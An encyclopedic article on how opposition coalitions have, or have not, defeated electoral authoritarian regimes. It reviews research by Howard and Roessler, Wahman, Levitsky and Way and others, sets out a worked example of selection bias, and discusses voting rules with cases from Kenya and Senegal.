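# How opposition coalitions have defeated electoral authoritarian regimes

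## Elections under authoritarian rule and the opposition's choice to unite

An electoral authoritarian regime is a government that holds multiparty elections but tilts them so heavily that they are not democratic. Opposition parties may run, campaign and win seats, but the ruler expects to win. Sometimes the ruler still loses, as in Kenya in 2002, when a party that had governed for decades fell to an alliance of regional and ethnic parties. An opposition coalition is an agreement between parties, made before the vote, to back a joint candidate, a joint list or each other's candidates. Many scholars and strategists have held that only a broad coalition can unseat such a ruler. *Why Oppositions Lose Together and Win Alone* (2026), written after a single party, Tisza, beat Viktor Orbán's Fidesz in Hungary that year, disputes this view.

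More people live under electoral autocracy than under any other kind of government. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026) counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025 in *Democracy Report 2026*, the V-Dem Institute's yearly survey. According to the analysis site Re: Russia, 57 of the autocracies were electoral, with 3.8 billion inhabitants, and 35 were closed, meaning that they held no multiparty elections for national power. Electoral autocracies were rare before the Cold War ended. Many of the early ones were one-party states that had opened up a little, but most of the growth since has come from democratic backsliding, according to Inclusive Peace's *Opposition Political Parties in Authoritarian Contexts* (2024).

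### Two definitions

*The Logic of Electoral Authoritarianism* (Schedler 2006) gives the broader definition. The country must hold regular elections for both the chief executive and a national assembly, under universal suffrage. Opposition parties can run and win seats, and repression of them is selective and intermittent rather than massive. But the state manipulates the elections so severely and systematically that they do not count as democratic. This definition excludes one-party states that let voters choose among the party's own members, and monarchies where voters elect a parliament but not the government. *Uniting Against Autocrats* (Wahman 2012), a dissertation on opposition coalitions, also excludes Iran, because an unelected Guardian Council holds ultimate power there.

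Some authoritarian rulers hold elections they have no real chance of losing, while others are vulnerable at the polls. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, Levitsky and Way (2010) call the second group competitive authoritarian regimes, a term they introduced in 2002, and describe the competition there as "real but unfair". Competition is real if the government does not regularly exclude major candidates, the opposition can campaign in public, and the official result bears some relation to the votes. They estimate that fraud in Serbia in 2000 and Ukraine in 2004 amounted to about 10 percent of the vote, enough to change the result but too little to make voting pointless.

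Political competition is unfair if the government violates at least one of three democratic standards: free elections, broad civil liberties and a reasonably level playing field. Since incumbents have some advantage everywhere, Levitsky and Way consider the playing field uneven only if rulers widely abuse state institutions for partisan ends, systematically favour their own side, and seriously handicap the opposition's ability to organize and compete.

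### Where flawed democracy ends

Scholars agree on clear cases of electoral authoritarianism but disagree about borderline ones. In *Elections Without Democracy*, Schedler (2002) lists seven conditions that a democratic election must meet. The office must carry real power, and opponents must be free to seek it. Voters must be able to learn about the opposition, all adults must have a vote, and nobody may coerce or bribe voters. Officials must count votes honestly and weigh them equally. The winners must be able to take office and serve out their terms. Schedler argues that a gross violation of any one condition makes the whole election undemocratic, however well it meets the others.

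Wahman accepts the list but prefers to measure how democratic a country is by degree. In Belarus in 2001, the government controlled the media and the electoral commission and manipulated the count, and opposition candidates faced harassment and even murder. In Mexico in 1997, there was no major fraud, and the ruling party's remaining advantage was mostly money. Neither election was fair, but a country that moved from Belarus's conditions to Mexico's would have become more democratic. Wahman draws the line between authoritarian and democratic regimes at 7.5 on a ten-point scale that combines two democracy indices, and admits that the exact cutoff is somewhat arbitrary.

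Adam Przeworski and his colleagues proposed a stricter test, the alternation rule, to avoid such judgments altogether. Under this rule, a country does not count as democratic until a ruling party has lost an election there. Anyone can check whether that has happened, but Botswana is a difficult case because its ruling party had never lost when these scholars wrote. Levitsky and Way class Botswana as competitive authoritarian because of unequal money and media, even though the voting and counting were reasonably clean. Wahman cites it to argue that democracy does not require a defeat. Levitsky and Way also list more than a dozen countries, from Albania to Zimbabwe, that were not democratic even though elections were uncertain and rulers sometimes lost.

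Schedler puts the difficulty in an equation:

v = p × i

Here v is the official result, p is what citizens prefer, and i is the integrity of the election, which equals 1 when the process is honest. Outsiders can see only v, so they cannot tell from a 70 percent result alone whether the ruling party is popular or cheated.

Vaguer labels do little to distinguish these regimes. Freedom House, an American organization that rates political rights, gave El Salvador, Latvia and Ukraine the same "partly free" score in 1992–1993, but only Ukraine fit the competitive authoritarian pattern. El Salvador's problem was the power of its army, and Latvia's was the denial of citizenship to residents of Russian descent. Where researchers draw the line between regime types determines which elections they count as tests of opposition coalitions.

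### Why rulers hold elections

Some autocrats had little choice but to hold elections. In 1990 the United States, Britain and France announced that they would link future aid to democratization and human rights, as Cold War subsidies to friendly dictators were drying up. According to Levitsky and Way, the number of legally single-party states in sub-Saharan Africa fell from 29 in 1989 to zero in 1994. Donors often paid little attention to anything beyond the vote itself, so a passable election could be enough to satisfy them. But donor pressure cannot fully explain why autocrats hold elections. Wahman points out that some introduced them before 1989, and that Zimbabwe went on holding them after it had lost all credibility with donors.

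Elections also help the ruler. Wahman takes four uses from Beatriz Magaloni's research on Mexico, which the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) and its forerunners governed from 1929 to 2000. The ruling party can use elections to distribute posts among its ambitious members, and a landslide victory shows them that they would have no future outside it. The results also show where the party's support is weak, and a few seats in parliament give opponents a reason not to protest in the streets. This last use is a form of co-optation, which means winning over an opponent with office, money or other favours. Leventoğlu, Malesky and Wen (2025), in *Synthesizing Theories of Authoritarian Elections*, fit five such functions into one model, which assumes only that elections can reveal new information.

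However, a landslide does little for a ruler if nobody believes it. Higashijima's *The Dictator's Dilemma at the Ballot Box* describes a trade-off in which heavy rigging destroys the benefits of holding the election, but clean voting makes it hard to win by a large margin. Rulers who can mobilize support by distributing money and goods should therefore need less blatant fraud.

Holding elections can endanger a dictatorship. Knutsen (2017), in *You'd think dictators would avoid elections. Here's why they don't*, reports that dictatorships since the Second World War have held elections every fifth year on average, yet half of those that broke down did so in an election year. The share would be nearer a fifth if elections made no difference. According to the version of the article on Good Authority, a dictatorship is about five times as likely to break down in an election year as when its last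 election was two to five years earlier. That version also reports less clear evidence that elections steady a dictatorship in the long run. The breakdown figures don't measure how often oppositions win, because a dictatorship can break down in an election year without losing the election.

### How rulers tilt the vote

Ruling parties build much of their financial advantage between elections, when few observers are present. Levitsky and Way report that Mexico's PRI reputedly drew $1 billion in illicit state funds in the early 1990s and admitted to outspending its two main rivals combined by 13 to 1 in 1994. In Taiwan, the Kuomintang had a business empire worth $4.5 billion and outspent its opponents by more than 50 to 1. Governments can also cut off the opposition's funding, as in Ukraine, where tax authorities routinely targeted firms that financed it.

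Television matters more than the press, because independent newspapers often reach only a small urban elite. Ukraine's presidential administration under Leonid Kuchma sent all the major stations written instructions on how to cover events. In Peru under Alberto Fujimori, the intelligence service paid private stations up to $1.5 million a month to limit coverage of opposition parties. Nord and colleagues find that media censorship is still the most common tactic, used in 32 of the 44 countries now becoming more autocratic.

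Authoritarian governments use courts and electoral commissions to make their other abuses look lawful. Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had his chief rival, Anwar Ibrahim, imprisoned on corruption and sodomy charges by a packed judiciary. Croatia's independent newspapers had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997. Schedler notes that presidents in Côte d'Ivoire, Kenya and Zambia tailored nationality clauses to keep their most serious competitors off the ballot.

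Other methods target voters. Officials can add names to the rolls or delete them, and can write identification rules that apply to everyone on paper but keep particular groups from voting. Party bosses buy votes. Intimidation kept the opposition out of parts of Cambodia and Zimbabwe. If all this fails, officials can stuff ballot boxes or falsify the totals. Electoral law may have a similar effect legally. In Mexico, a "governability clause" preserved the PRI's majority in the legislature on little more than a third of the vote.

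Authoritarian rulers change how they manipulate elections as conditions change. Mexico's PRI relied on fraud in the early 1980s, then on its advantages in money and media as reforms made the vote count more honest. When those advantages also shrank, its local bosses turned to intimidation and vote buying, mostly without effect. Schedler does not know whether other regimes follow the same sequence.

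Even a ruler who has all these tools is vulnerable after losing public support. The ruler must then either steal the election openly, and face isolation abroad and conflict at home, or accept the count and perhaps lose. Levitsky and Way argue that a regime's survival depends mainly on the country's ties to the West and on how well organized the ruling party and state are. An election also gives scattered opponents a date on which to act together.

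### Losing, leaving and democratizing

"Opposition victory" often refers to any of three events. In the first, the ruler loses the vote, though official figures can hide the loss, as they did in Serbia and Ukraine. The second is turnover, the replacement of the ruling party or leader after an election, whether or not the country becomes more democratic. In the third, the country becomes more democratic, with fairer elections and a freer press under the new government. Howard and Roessler (2006), in *Liberalizing Electoral Outcomes in Competitive Authoritarian Regimes*, use the term "liberalizing electoral outcome" for an election after which an authoritarian country becomes markedly freer.

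Turnover often does not lead to democracy. Levitsky and Way followed 35 competitive authoritarian regimes from 1990 to 2008. In ten, the ruler or a chosen heir held on. The other 25 had a turnover, and 15 of them democratized. In the other ten of those 25, the ruler fell at least once but the successors governed undemocratically. Turnover may not have caused democratization in all 15 cases, since Mexico and Taiwan had arguably democratized before their ruling parties lost.

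Wahman attributes the disappointments to incentives. An opposition party has reason to want neutral institutions when the existing ones are biased against it, whether or not it values fair competition. It has less reason to want them once it wins power and the bias works in its favor. For example, when Kuchma challenged Ukraine's president in 1994, the government shut down a television station that supported him. After winning, Kuchma disbanded the broadcasting council his predecessor had appointed, then built the system of press control described above.

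### Ways to unite, and what uniting is for

Coalitions take several forms. Parties may back a joint presidential candidate while still competing for parliament, or put their candidates on a joint list under a single name. Where each district elects one member, they can divide the districts among themselves. In a stand-down agreement, some parties do not run, so that another can be the ruler's only challenger. This requires less cooperation, since the parties need not share a programme or even appear together. In a two-round presidential election, parties can run separately in the first round and endorse whichever of their candidates reaches the run-off. They avoid having to agree on a leader beforehand, but have only the time between the rounds to organize a common campaign.

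The most complete form of coalition is a merger into one party. Even a merger may not last, since Wahman found that Kenya's parties have been as unstable as its coalitions. He generally treats all the forms as one category because the voting rules often determine which one parties choose. However, the forms involve different sacrifices. A party on a joint list keeps candidates in the race, whereas one that stands down may receive only a promise in return.

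Opposition parties can unite, build up a single party's organization, hold mass protests, boycott elections or appeal for foreign help, according to Oren Samet's research, which Stanford's centre on democracy and development (CDDRL) summarizes in *Resisting Electoral Authoritarianism*. A boycott denies the ruler some legitimacy but gives up the chance to benefit from the ruler's mistakes. In *Opposition strategies and electoral challenges under autocracy*, a brief for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, Samet concludes that none of the five strategies reliably leads to victory.

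The first reason to form a coalition is to pool votes, since a ruler with 40 percent beats two rivals with 30 percent each. The partners can pool money too, and monitor more polling stations than any one party could. A coalition is also supposed to change expectations. If landslides persuade voters and politicians that opposition is hopeless, a united challenger may persuade them that the ruler can lose, which would give donors and wavering officials a reason to reconsider whom they support.

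Finally, unity is supposed to make repression riskier. Jailing a joint candidate may anger the supporters of every party in the coalition instead of just one, and a police chief who expects a new government next year has reason to hesitate. This is the weakest part of the case. Samet warns that a coalition that looks popular and threatening gives the ruler more reason to repress it. In especially repressive countries such as Ethiopia and Cambodia, ruling parties have often been able to neutralize or eliminate coalitions.

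## What the statistics show, and whether coalitions cause rulers to lose

United oppositions beat authoritarian rulers more often than divided oppositions. Researchers have found this in several sets of elections, and few dispute it, but they disagree about why. Uniting may help an opposition win, or parties may unite mainly when they are already likely to win. If the second explanation accounts for most of the pattern, an opposition that unites against a secure ruler is much less likely to win than the average success rates suggest.

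### Howard and Roessler's finding

Howard and Roessler made the best-known statistical case for coalitions. They compared elections across competitive authoritarian regimes, then used Kenya to trace how the pattern might come about. They were trying to explain liberalizing electoral outcomes, and a new president alone did not count as one. They emphasized opposition leaders' decision to form a coalition that could credibly challenge the ruling party. Wahman reads their results as showing that this decision was the most important factor.

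The finding had practical appeal because an opposition leader can do little about the economy or the loyalty of the army, but can negotiate with other parties. International organizations that support democracy had made coalition building one of their main strategies in electoral authoritarian regimes.

In Kenya in 2002, the united opposition won with roughly the same share of the presidential vote that opposition candidates had received in total in each of the 1992 and 1997 elections, when they ran separately and lost. The political scientist Stephen Ndegwa called the result "a victory ten years delayed". Howard and Roessler conclude that the opposition had become better organized, not more popular.

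Comparing Kenya's elections with each other is more convincing than comparing Kenya with another country, because its ethnic groups, institutions and ruling party were much the same in all three. But in 2002, besides being organized differently, the opposition faced a successor instead of a sitting president, because the constitution barred President Daniel arap Moi from running again.

The statistical half of Howard and Roessler's study rests on few elections. Wahman describes his set of 251 elections as almost five times the size of theirs, which implies that they had about 50. In another of his datasets, only about 20 percent of elections had a coordinated opposition. At that rate, Howard and Roessler would have had about ten coalitions. If six of those ten had led to liberalization, for example, the success rate would be 60 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from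 about 26 to 88 percent. Reclassifying one election would move the rate by ten percentage points. A sample of this size can reveal a large effect but cannot measure it precisely, especially once researchers try to account for other differences between the countries.

### Weak rulers and secure ones

An opposition coalition may matter much more against some kinds of rulers than others. Donno (2013), in *Elections and Democratization in Authoritarian Regimes*, tested this on elections from 1990 to 2007, separating competitive authoritarian regimes from hegemonic ones, where the ruler is in no real danger of losing. Donno examined pressure from opposition coalitions and from international conditionality, meaning that foreign governments or organizations make aid or other benefits depend on political reform.

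Rulers in competitive regimes were more vulnerable to pressure, and Donno concludes that this is why their elections lead to democracy more often. Competition does not bring democracy without that pressure. Donno also checked whether competitive regimes democratized more often because power changed hands more often there, because their elections were better run, or because they were already liberalizing. The evidence supported none of these explanations.

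In an earlier study of 158 regimes from 1975 to 2004, Brownlee (2009) found that competitive authoritarian regimes were no more likely to fall than other dictatorships, but democracy was more likely to follow when they did. Donno's results offer a reason for this.

Donno's approach also deals with part of the selection problem, because it compares coalitions in regimes of the same broad type. But the competitive group still includes both rulers who are close to collapse and rulers who can expect to win comfortably for another decade. If parties unite mostly against the weaker rulers, a comparison within the group will still make coalitions look more effective than they are.

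### Votes, office and democracy

Howard and Roessler's outcome measure combines the ruler's defeat with the country's democratization. Wahman's *Opposition Coalitions and Democratization by Election* (2012) examines the two separately, using 251 authoritarian elections in 86 countries from 1973 to 2004. United oppositions were more likely to win. Democracy also improved, but the improvement was short-lived and closely tied to opposition victories. Wahman therefore argues that coalitions have an "alternation effect", meaning that they raise the chance of turnover.

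Even the short-lived improvement may partly reflect how democracy is measured. The standard indices tend to rise when a ruling party loses an election, whether or not the new government changes anything, so a turnover will look like a step towards democracy in a study that compares scores shortly before and after the vote. Wahman found no clear difference between the later democratic records of newly elected and re-elected governments, which fits his argument about the incentives of winners.

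This does not fit easily with Donno, who links coalitions to democratization and does not find that turnover explains the contrast between regime types. The two may disagree partly because they study different periods. Wahman's data begin in 1973, when Western governments were more willing to support friendly dictators, while all of Donno's elections took place after the Cold War had begun to wind down. It also matters how long each researcher waits before measuring democracy, since Wahman's main point is that the gains fade.

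Vote shares are a third measure of success. Samet (2024), in *When you come at the king*, finds that coalitions can improve the opposition's performance considerably but warns that a near-win may provoke retaliation. According to CDDRL's *A Dangerous Dilemma for Strong Oppositions Under Authoritarianism*, his data cover 286 elections between 1990 and 2022 in which the same leader or party had already ruled for at least ten years. Coalitions ran in 58 of them, and 28 ended in turnover. The median coalition won 36 percent of the vote, compared with 13 percent for the median individual party.

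Much of the 23-point gap may come from adding together votes the parties would have won separately. If three parties with 12 percent each form a coalition and keep all their voters, the coalition gets 36 percent without persuading anyone new. Pooling votes can decide a close race, but it achieves much less against a ruler with 60 percent. To show that a coalition attracts new support, researchers would have to compare its vote with the combined vote its members could have expected separately.

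Feldman and McCoy (2024), in *Bet on Big-Tent Opposition Electoral Coalitions to Defeat Democratic Backsliding*, started with all 448 elections for a head of state or government between 2013 and mid-2023 and picked out 80 in which the ruling party or leader had presided over a decline in democracy. Oppositions won 50 percent of the elections in which they formed a full coalition, 23 percent of those in which they formed none, and 13 percent of those in which they formed only a partial one.

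Feldman and McCoy counted an alliance only if it was unusual, for instance because the partners were ideologically hostile to each other, so an ordinary pact between similar parties might not qualify. Most of the 80 elections had no coalition, so the 50 percent comes from few cases. Researchers also have to judge whether an alliance was broad enough to count as full, and an alliance that lost can look narrower in hindsight. The sample includes democracies in decline, such as Brazil in 2022 and the United States in 2020, where the ruler's advantages were much smaller than in an electoral authoritarian regime.

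### When parties decide to unite

Parties do not form coalitions at random, because coalitions require effort and sacrifices. In *Offices and policies*, Wahman (2011) examined 111 competitive authoritarian elections and found that coalitions were more likely where conditions favoured an opposition victory and where the opposition parties' policies differed clearly from the government's. Both factors mattered more than the electoral system. In an earlier analysis of 104 elections from 1989 to 2004, Wahman also found that coalitions were associated with the government's economic performance and the parties' policy positions.

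His explanation starts from the fact that many opposition parties in these countries compete by promising their supporters jobs, contracts and other favours, and disagree little over policy. Such a party does not much mind whom it governs with. If the ruler looks secure, it gains little by giup its candidate for a joint campaign that is likely to lose. It can instead run alone, win some local seats for its region or ethnic group, and perhaps accept an offer from the government afterwards. Once the ruler looks beatable, the party has more reason to join a coalition because it has a realistic chance of sharing national power.

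Wahman concedes that his statistical analysis measured both the chance of victory and the policy distance between parties imperfectly. He therefore also interviewed 24 people in Nairobi in 2010, half of them current or former ministers and members of parliament, about Kenyan coalition decisions. Their accounts supported the statistical result. Politicians who joined the winning side in 2002 may falsely remember having expected to win, but the interviews and the statistics are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

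Experience may be another reason why some oppositions unite. Ajwang and Lugano, in *From political novices to strategists*, argue that repeated elections teach African opposition leaders to coordinate. Leaders who have fought several elections may also have learned to campaign and to guard the vote count. If they then win as a coalition, it is hard to tell how much of the victory came from uniting and how much from these other skills.

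The evidence so far implies that raw success rates make coalitions look too good. But in Feldman and McCoy's data, full coalitions were more common where conditions were worse, which could have the opposite effect. No opposition formed a full coalition where press freedom was satisfactory, compared with one in seven where it was problematic and one in four where it was worse. Full coalitions also appeared in a third of the elections held after severe backsliding, but only about a tenth of those held after mild backsliding. Parties seem to have put off uniting until they thought it was their last chance, and by then it was often too late. Every opposition that competed after severe backsliding lost, whatever its strategy.

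If coalitions tend to form under the worst conditions, their overall success rate will understate how much they help. Feldman and McCoy's breakdown suggests this is the case. When they left out the severe cases, full coalitions won about three times as often as oppositions that did not unite, a larger ratio than in the whole sample. Partial coalitions may have done poorly for the same reason, since a third of the severe cases had one.

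Opposition parties may unite because they are more desperate after a government has suppressed the press and packed the courts, or because they are more hopeful after a bad economy has lost it voters. Both conditions can exist under the same government. Researchers therefore cannot assume that selection bias always exaggerates the benefit of uniting. The direction of the error depends on which elections they have collected and how many of each kind they include.

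### A worked example

A hypothetical set of 100 elections shows how the problem arises. Forty take place in weak regimes and sixty in strong ones, and the researcher knows which regimes are weak.

| Regime | United oppositions | Divided oppositions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (40 elections) | 12 wins in 24 (50%) | 4 wins in 16 (25%) | 25 points |
| Strong (60 elections) | 1 win in 10 (10%) | 5 wins in 50 (10%) | 0 points |
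| All (100 elections) | 13 wins in 34 (38%) | 9 wins in 66 (14%) | 25 points |

Someone who saw only the bottom row would conclude that uniting raises the chance of victory by about 25 points. But most of the coalitions formed in weak regimes, where even divided oppositions did fairly well. To find the average effect across all 100 elections, the researcher has to weight each regime type by its share of the total:

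(40/100 × 25) + (60/100 × 0) = 10 points

If united and divided oppositions facing equally strong regimes would have had the same chances of winning without a coalition, the true average effect of forming one is less than half of the raw gap between them.

The average effect of uniting differs from ten points when the united and divided oppositions are considered separately. Of the 34 oppositions that united, 24 were in weak regimes, so uniting raised their chances by an average of 24/34 × 25, or about 18 points. Without a coalition they would have won about 21 percent of the time, seven points more than the oppositions that stayed divided, and that difference is the part of the raw gap that comes from selection. For the 66 that stayed divided, uniting would have added only about six points on average, because 50 of them faced strong regimes. An adviser who quoted the 25-point gap to one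 of those 50 would badly mislead it, although the figure happens to be right for an opposition in a weak regime.

Now suppose that coalitions form mainly when elections are hard to win. In 40 hard elections, united oppositions win 4 out of 20 and divided ones 2 out of 20. In 60 easier elections, united oppositions win 6 out of 10 and divided ones 25 out of 50. Uniting raises the win rate by ten percentage points in both groups. Yet in the combined figures, united oppositions win 33 percent of the time and divided ones 39 percent, so coalitions appear to hurt the opposition's chances.

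Researchers have to infer a ruler's strength from signs such as past election results, economic growth or the unity of the ruling party, and how well the opposition has organized affects some of those signs.

### Other reasons why rulers lose

Levitsky and Way offer the most developed alternative to Howard and Roessler's explanation. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, they start with a country's linkage to the West, meaning its trade, migration, education, aid and media ties to the United States and the European Union. Where these ties were dense, election abuses attracted attention abroad, and many people at home stood to lose if the country became isolated. Regimes in these countries usually democratized, even when the ruling party was strong.

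Where ties to the West were weak, the ruler's own organization mattered more. Rulers with a disciplined party and a loyal security force could withstand even a large opposition movement. Rulers without them were in danger, especially if their country was small or dependent enough for Western governments to pressure it effectively. Levitsky and Way call this vulnerability leverage. When such rulers fell, their successors were often no more democratic.

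Under this theory, coalitions look like a by-product of the ruling party's decline. A party that is breaking up will probably lose votes, and the politicians who leave it bring the opposition money, supporters and sometimes a candidate. Valerie Bunce and Sharon Wolchik, who compared elections in postcommunist countries, give the opposition's own efforts much more credit. The two views can be combined, as in the invented example, where regime strength explains most of the variation in results but uniting still doubles the chance of victory in weak regimes.

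Malaysia is a difficult case for both sides. Levitsky and Way regarded its ruling party as well organized and its regime as stable, but the party lost in 2018 to an opposition coalition led by Mahathir Mohamad, the former prime minister. The coalition clearly mattered, but so did the split in the ruling party that had made Mahathir the coalition's leader.

Recent work on backsliding governments partly supports the emphasis on organization. In *Winning the Uneven Playing Field*, Seki studied 21 cases from 2016 to 2024, looking for combinations of conditions instead of average effects. Rulers who survived had strong parties, faced weak institutional checks and had suppressed civil society. The last of these most clearly separated the survivors from the losers. In Poland and Zambia, ruling parties with strong organizations lost because they had failed to suppress civil society. Seki lists Hungary's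 Fidesz among the survivors, but its defeat in 2026 shows that this combination does not protect a ruler indefinitely.

Rulers may also lose because voters punish them for attacking democracy. Hern (2025), in *Visibility of autocratization and election outcomes*, examined 98 competitive elections in 25 African countries and found that voters punished these attacks only when they were visible. Most citizens can recognize the arrest of an opposition candidate as undemocratic, but fewer will notice a change in how judges are appointed or understand its purpose.

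In *When Do Autocratizing Incumbents Lose Elections?*, Hern and Jacob extended this argument to 105 elections in 63 countries between 1995 and 2024. In each, a leader or party that had been eroding democracy sought another term. These incumbents lost 30 of the elections, 22 of 54 in democracies (41 percent) and only 8 of 51 in autocracies (16 percent). Results that pool all 105 elections therefore mostly reflect what happens where democracy is still intact enough for voters to remove a government.

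Hern and Jacob measured the visibility of attacks on democracy by combining 11 expert ratings of things like political killings, censorship and internet shutdowns. They compared each country with its own past, so a government scored highly if it had become more openly repressive than was usual there. A second index covers 23 subtler tactics, such as packing courts and manipulating the voter register. They also measured the scope of attacks by counting how many of six areas of democracy were deteriorating at once. An increase of one standard deviation in visibility was associated with a rise in the ruler's estimated chance of defeat of about 10 percentage points overall and about 8 in autocracies. Subtle attacks had no clear relationship with defeat, and in autocracies broader attacks were associated with the ruler's survival.

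Their estimates also link defeat to stronger checks on the executive from courts and legislatures, but the overview on their companion website attributes defeat to the erosion of those checks. The estimates make more sense for autocracies, because a court that can still overrule the government may keep an opposition candidate on the ballot or prevent officials from changing the count.

The predictors listed in Hern and Jacob's *Conceptual Framework* include polarization, protest, economic growth, unemployment and public support for democracy, but not whether the opposition united. So we can't tell from the study whether a coalition would have added to the effect of visible repression.

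Earlier studies may have overstated the effect of coalitions by leaving out repression. If a government jails a popular journalist, the arrest may anger voters and also convince rival parties that they have to work together. A researcher who ignores repression will then credit the coalition with votes the ruler lost because of the arrest. But angry voters need someone to vote for, and a joint candidate may turn their anger into a defeat for the ruler. Distinguishing these possibilities requires data on both repression and coalitions, including the order in which they happened.

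### What would separate cause from selection

Researchers would learn most from information collected before the parties began to negotiate. They could use polls, economic figures, splits in the ruling party and recent repression to estimate the opposition's chances at that point. They could then make a fair comparison between elections where the opposition had similar chances but made different decisions about uniting. Measurements taken later are less useful because a coalition can itself raise the opposition's poll numbers or encourage ruling-party politicians to leave.

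Even good data of this kind would miss private information that party leaders may have, such as unpublished polls or the knowledge that a minister is about to resign. There are also very few defeats to study. Samet's 286 elections contain 28 turnovers, and dividing those by regime strength, region and the state of the economy soon leaves one or two in each group. Panzano and Bochev, in *Electoral Resistance Against Autocratization*, take a more manageable approach, studying about 90 elections in 11 countries of Southeast Europe. They treat an opposition alliance as one condition among several, alongside the opposition's past results, protest, the electoral system and the cohesion of the ruling side.

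Coalitions that nearly formed would be especially informative when they collapsed for reasons less related to the ruler's strength, such as a leader's death or personal dislike between two politicians. These cases give a better idea of how a united opposition would have done if it had stayed divided. Many other negotiations fail because the parties see no chance of winning, and comparing those with successful negotiations would repeat the selection problem. Finding the useful cases would take detailed histories of individual negotiations, including ones that outsiders barely noticed.

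Researchers can also compare districts within a single election, where the president, the economy and the national media are the same everywhere and only the opposition's arrangements differ. Parties may still choose to cooperate in the districts they expect to win, so the researcher would need to know how the parties divided up the districts. An arrangement that followed a simple rule, such as letting only the opposition party that came second last time run, would be easier to study than one that leaders negotiated seat by seat.

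Poland's election in October 2023 comes close to such a comparison. Democracy had declined severely under the governing Law and Justice party, past the level at which every opposition in Feldman and McCoy's data had lost. The opposition parties made a formal pact for the Senate but ran separately for the lower house, forming a coalition only after the vote, and won both chambers. The Senate has one seat per district, so rival opposition candidates could have split the vote and let the government win seats. The lower house distributes its seats roughly in proportion to votes, so running separately there did the opposition much less harm.

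## How voting rules reward or punish division

How much a divided opposition loses depends on the voting rules, as it did in elections to Poland's two chambers of parliament. The rules also determine whether opposition parties have to agree months before election day or can wait until after a first round of voting.

### The same votes in one round and in two

In a single-round presidential election, the candidate with the most votes wins, even without a majority. Suppose the ruler gets 38 percent, opposition party A gets 33 percent and party B gets 29 percent. The ruler stays in office although 62 percent of voters chose someone else. To prevent this, A and B have to settle on one candidate before nominations close, when neither knows for certain which is more popular.

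Now suppose the winner needs an absolute majority, with a run-off between the top two if nobody gets one. The ruler and A go through, and B's supporters decide the result. Vote transfer is the share of one party's supporters who vote for the coalition's candidate when their own party does not run. If turnout stays the same and the rest of B's supporters vote for the ruler, A wins when

33 + 29t > 38 + 29(1 − t)

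where t is the vote transfer. This gives t > 34/58, so A needs more than about 59 percent of B's voters. If the reluctant ones stay at home instead of voting for the ruler, A needs only a little over 17 percent.

In a run-off, A would need the same 59 percent as the joint candidate in a single round, so B's voters accepting A is no less important. A run-off helps because the first round shows which party is stronger and eliminates B, so B doesn't have to agree to withdraw. But the run-off takes place only if the ruler falls short of a majority. A ruler with 48 percent can avoid a one-on-one contest by stuffing enough ballot boxes to get just over 50.

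Many unpopular rulers have benefited from a split field. *Coordination among Opposition Parties in Authoritarian Elections* (Gandhi 2008) lists 21 presidential elections under dictatorship between 1946 and 2002 in which the regime's candidate got less than half the vote against two or more opponents. Thirteen of them had no run-off. In South Korea in 1987, Roh Tae-woo won with 36 percent because neither Kim Dae-jung nor Kim Young-sam, who together took 54 percent, would withdraw. The elections on Gandhi's list are only potential failures of coordination, since some people who voted for a losing opponent might not have voted for a joint candidate.

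### Moi's two minority victories

Kenya's president, Daniel arap Moi, legalized opposition parties in December 1991, after foreign donors suspended new aid. The Forum for the Restoration of Democracy (FORD), until then a pressure group, became a party with a large following, but it split because its leaders could not agree on a presidential candidate. Kenneth Matiba, a Kikuyu, led one faction and Oginga Odinga, a Luo, led the other. Mwai Kibaki, another Kikuyu and a former vice-president, had left Moi's government to found the Democratic Party.

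In December 1992 Moi won with 36 percent of the vote, against 26 for Matiba, 19 for Kibaki and 17 for Odinga. Five years later he won with 40 percent. Kibaki got 31 percent, Odinga's son Raila 11, and Michael Wamalwa and Charity Ngilu about 8 each.

Moi had also changed the rules in August 1992, when a parliament made up entirely of his own party, KANU, required the winner to get at least 25 percent of the vote in five of the eight provinces. Moi passed that mark in exactly five provinces, Matiba in three, Kibaki in two and Odinga in one. A single candidate with all three opponents' votes would have passed it in all eight, though only just in the North Eastern province. The requirement was therefore a serious obstacle for regional candidates, but it would not have stopped a united opposition that kept its voters.

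The same amendment required the president to choose ministers only from his own party, so a joint candidate could not legally have given cabinet posts to the other parties. Accounts differ on what would have happened if nobody had met the 25 percent requirement. Foeken and Dietz (2000), in *Of ethnicity, manipulation and observation*, describe a run-off between the two leading candidates, but Brown (2001), in *Authoritarian leaders and multiparty elections in Africa*, says the law did not provide for one.

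Scholars disagree about whether a united opposition would have beaten Moi in the 1992 presidential election. Foeken and Dietz think it would have won easily. Brown points out that some voters would have preferred Moi to a president from a rival ethnic group. If Odinga had been FORD's only candidate, many of its Kikuyu supporters would have switched to Kibaki, and if Matiba had been, he would have put off many non-Kikuyu voters. Only a joint candidate of FORD and the Democratic Party might have won, and Brown suspects that KANU would then have rigged the election more heavily.

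According to the official results, if Matiba had been the only challenger in 1992, he would have needed about 64 percent of Kibaki's and Odinga's supporters to beat Moi, assuming that the rest voted for Moi. In 1997 Kibaki would have needed about 68 percent of those who voted for the next three candidates. Ngilu, a political outsider whom the main parties briefly considered as a compromise candidate that year, would have needed about 83 percent of the other challengers' supporters because she had so few of her own. These are high figures for a country where people voted largely along ethnic lines. They were not impossible, since Kibaki won 62 percent of the vote as the joint candidate in 2002, but Moi was no longer running.

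### Senegal's run-offs

Senegal's opposition has beaten the government in three presidential elections, all held under a two-round system.

| Year | First round (%) | Run-off (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Diouf (president) 41.3, Wade 31.0, Niasse 16.8, Kâ 7.1 | Wade 58.5, Diouf 41.5 |
| 2012 | Wade (president) 34.8, Sall 26.5, Niasse 13, Dieng 11 | Sall 65.8, Wade 34.2 |
| 2024 | Faye 54.3, Ba (governing coalition) 35.8 | None |

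By 2000 the Socialist Party had governed for forty years. Abdoulaye Wade, the veteran opposition leader, had the support of several left-wing parties, but Moustapha Niasse and Djibo Kâ, who had both recently left the Socialists, ran against him as well as against President Abdou Diouf. *Le baobab a été déraciné*, by Diop, Diouf and Diaw, describes how the three challengers nevertheless worked together before the vote. They formed a front with two minor candidates, which scrutinized the electoral register and organized a march against the secret printing of voter cards in Israel.

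Wade finished the first round, on 27 February, more than ten points behind Diouf. On 7 March the opposition formed a new front to support Wade, who promised to make Niasse prime minister. Niasse rejected every approach from President Diouf, but Kâ wavered and then returned to him.

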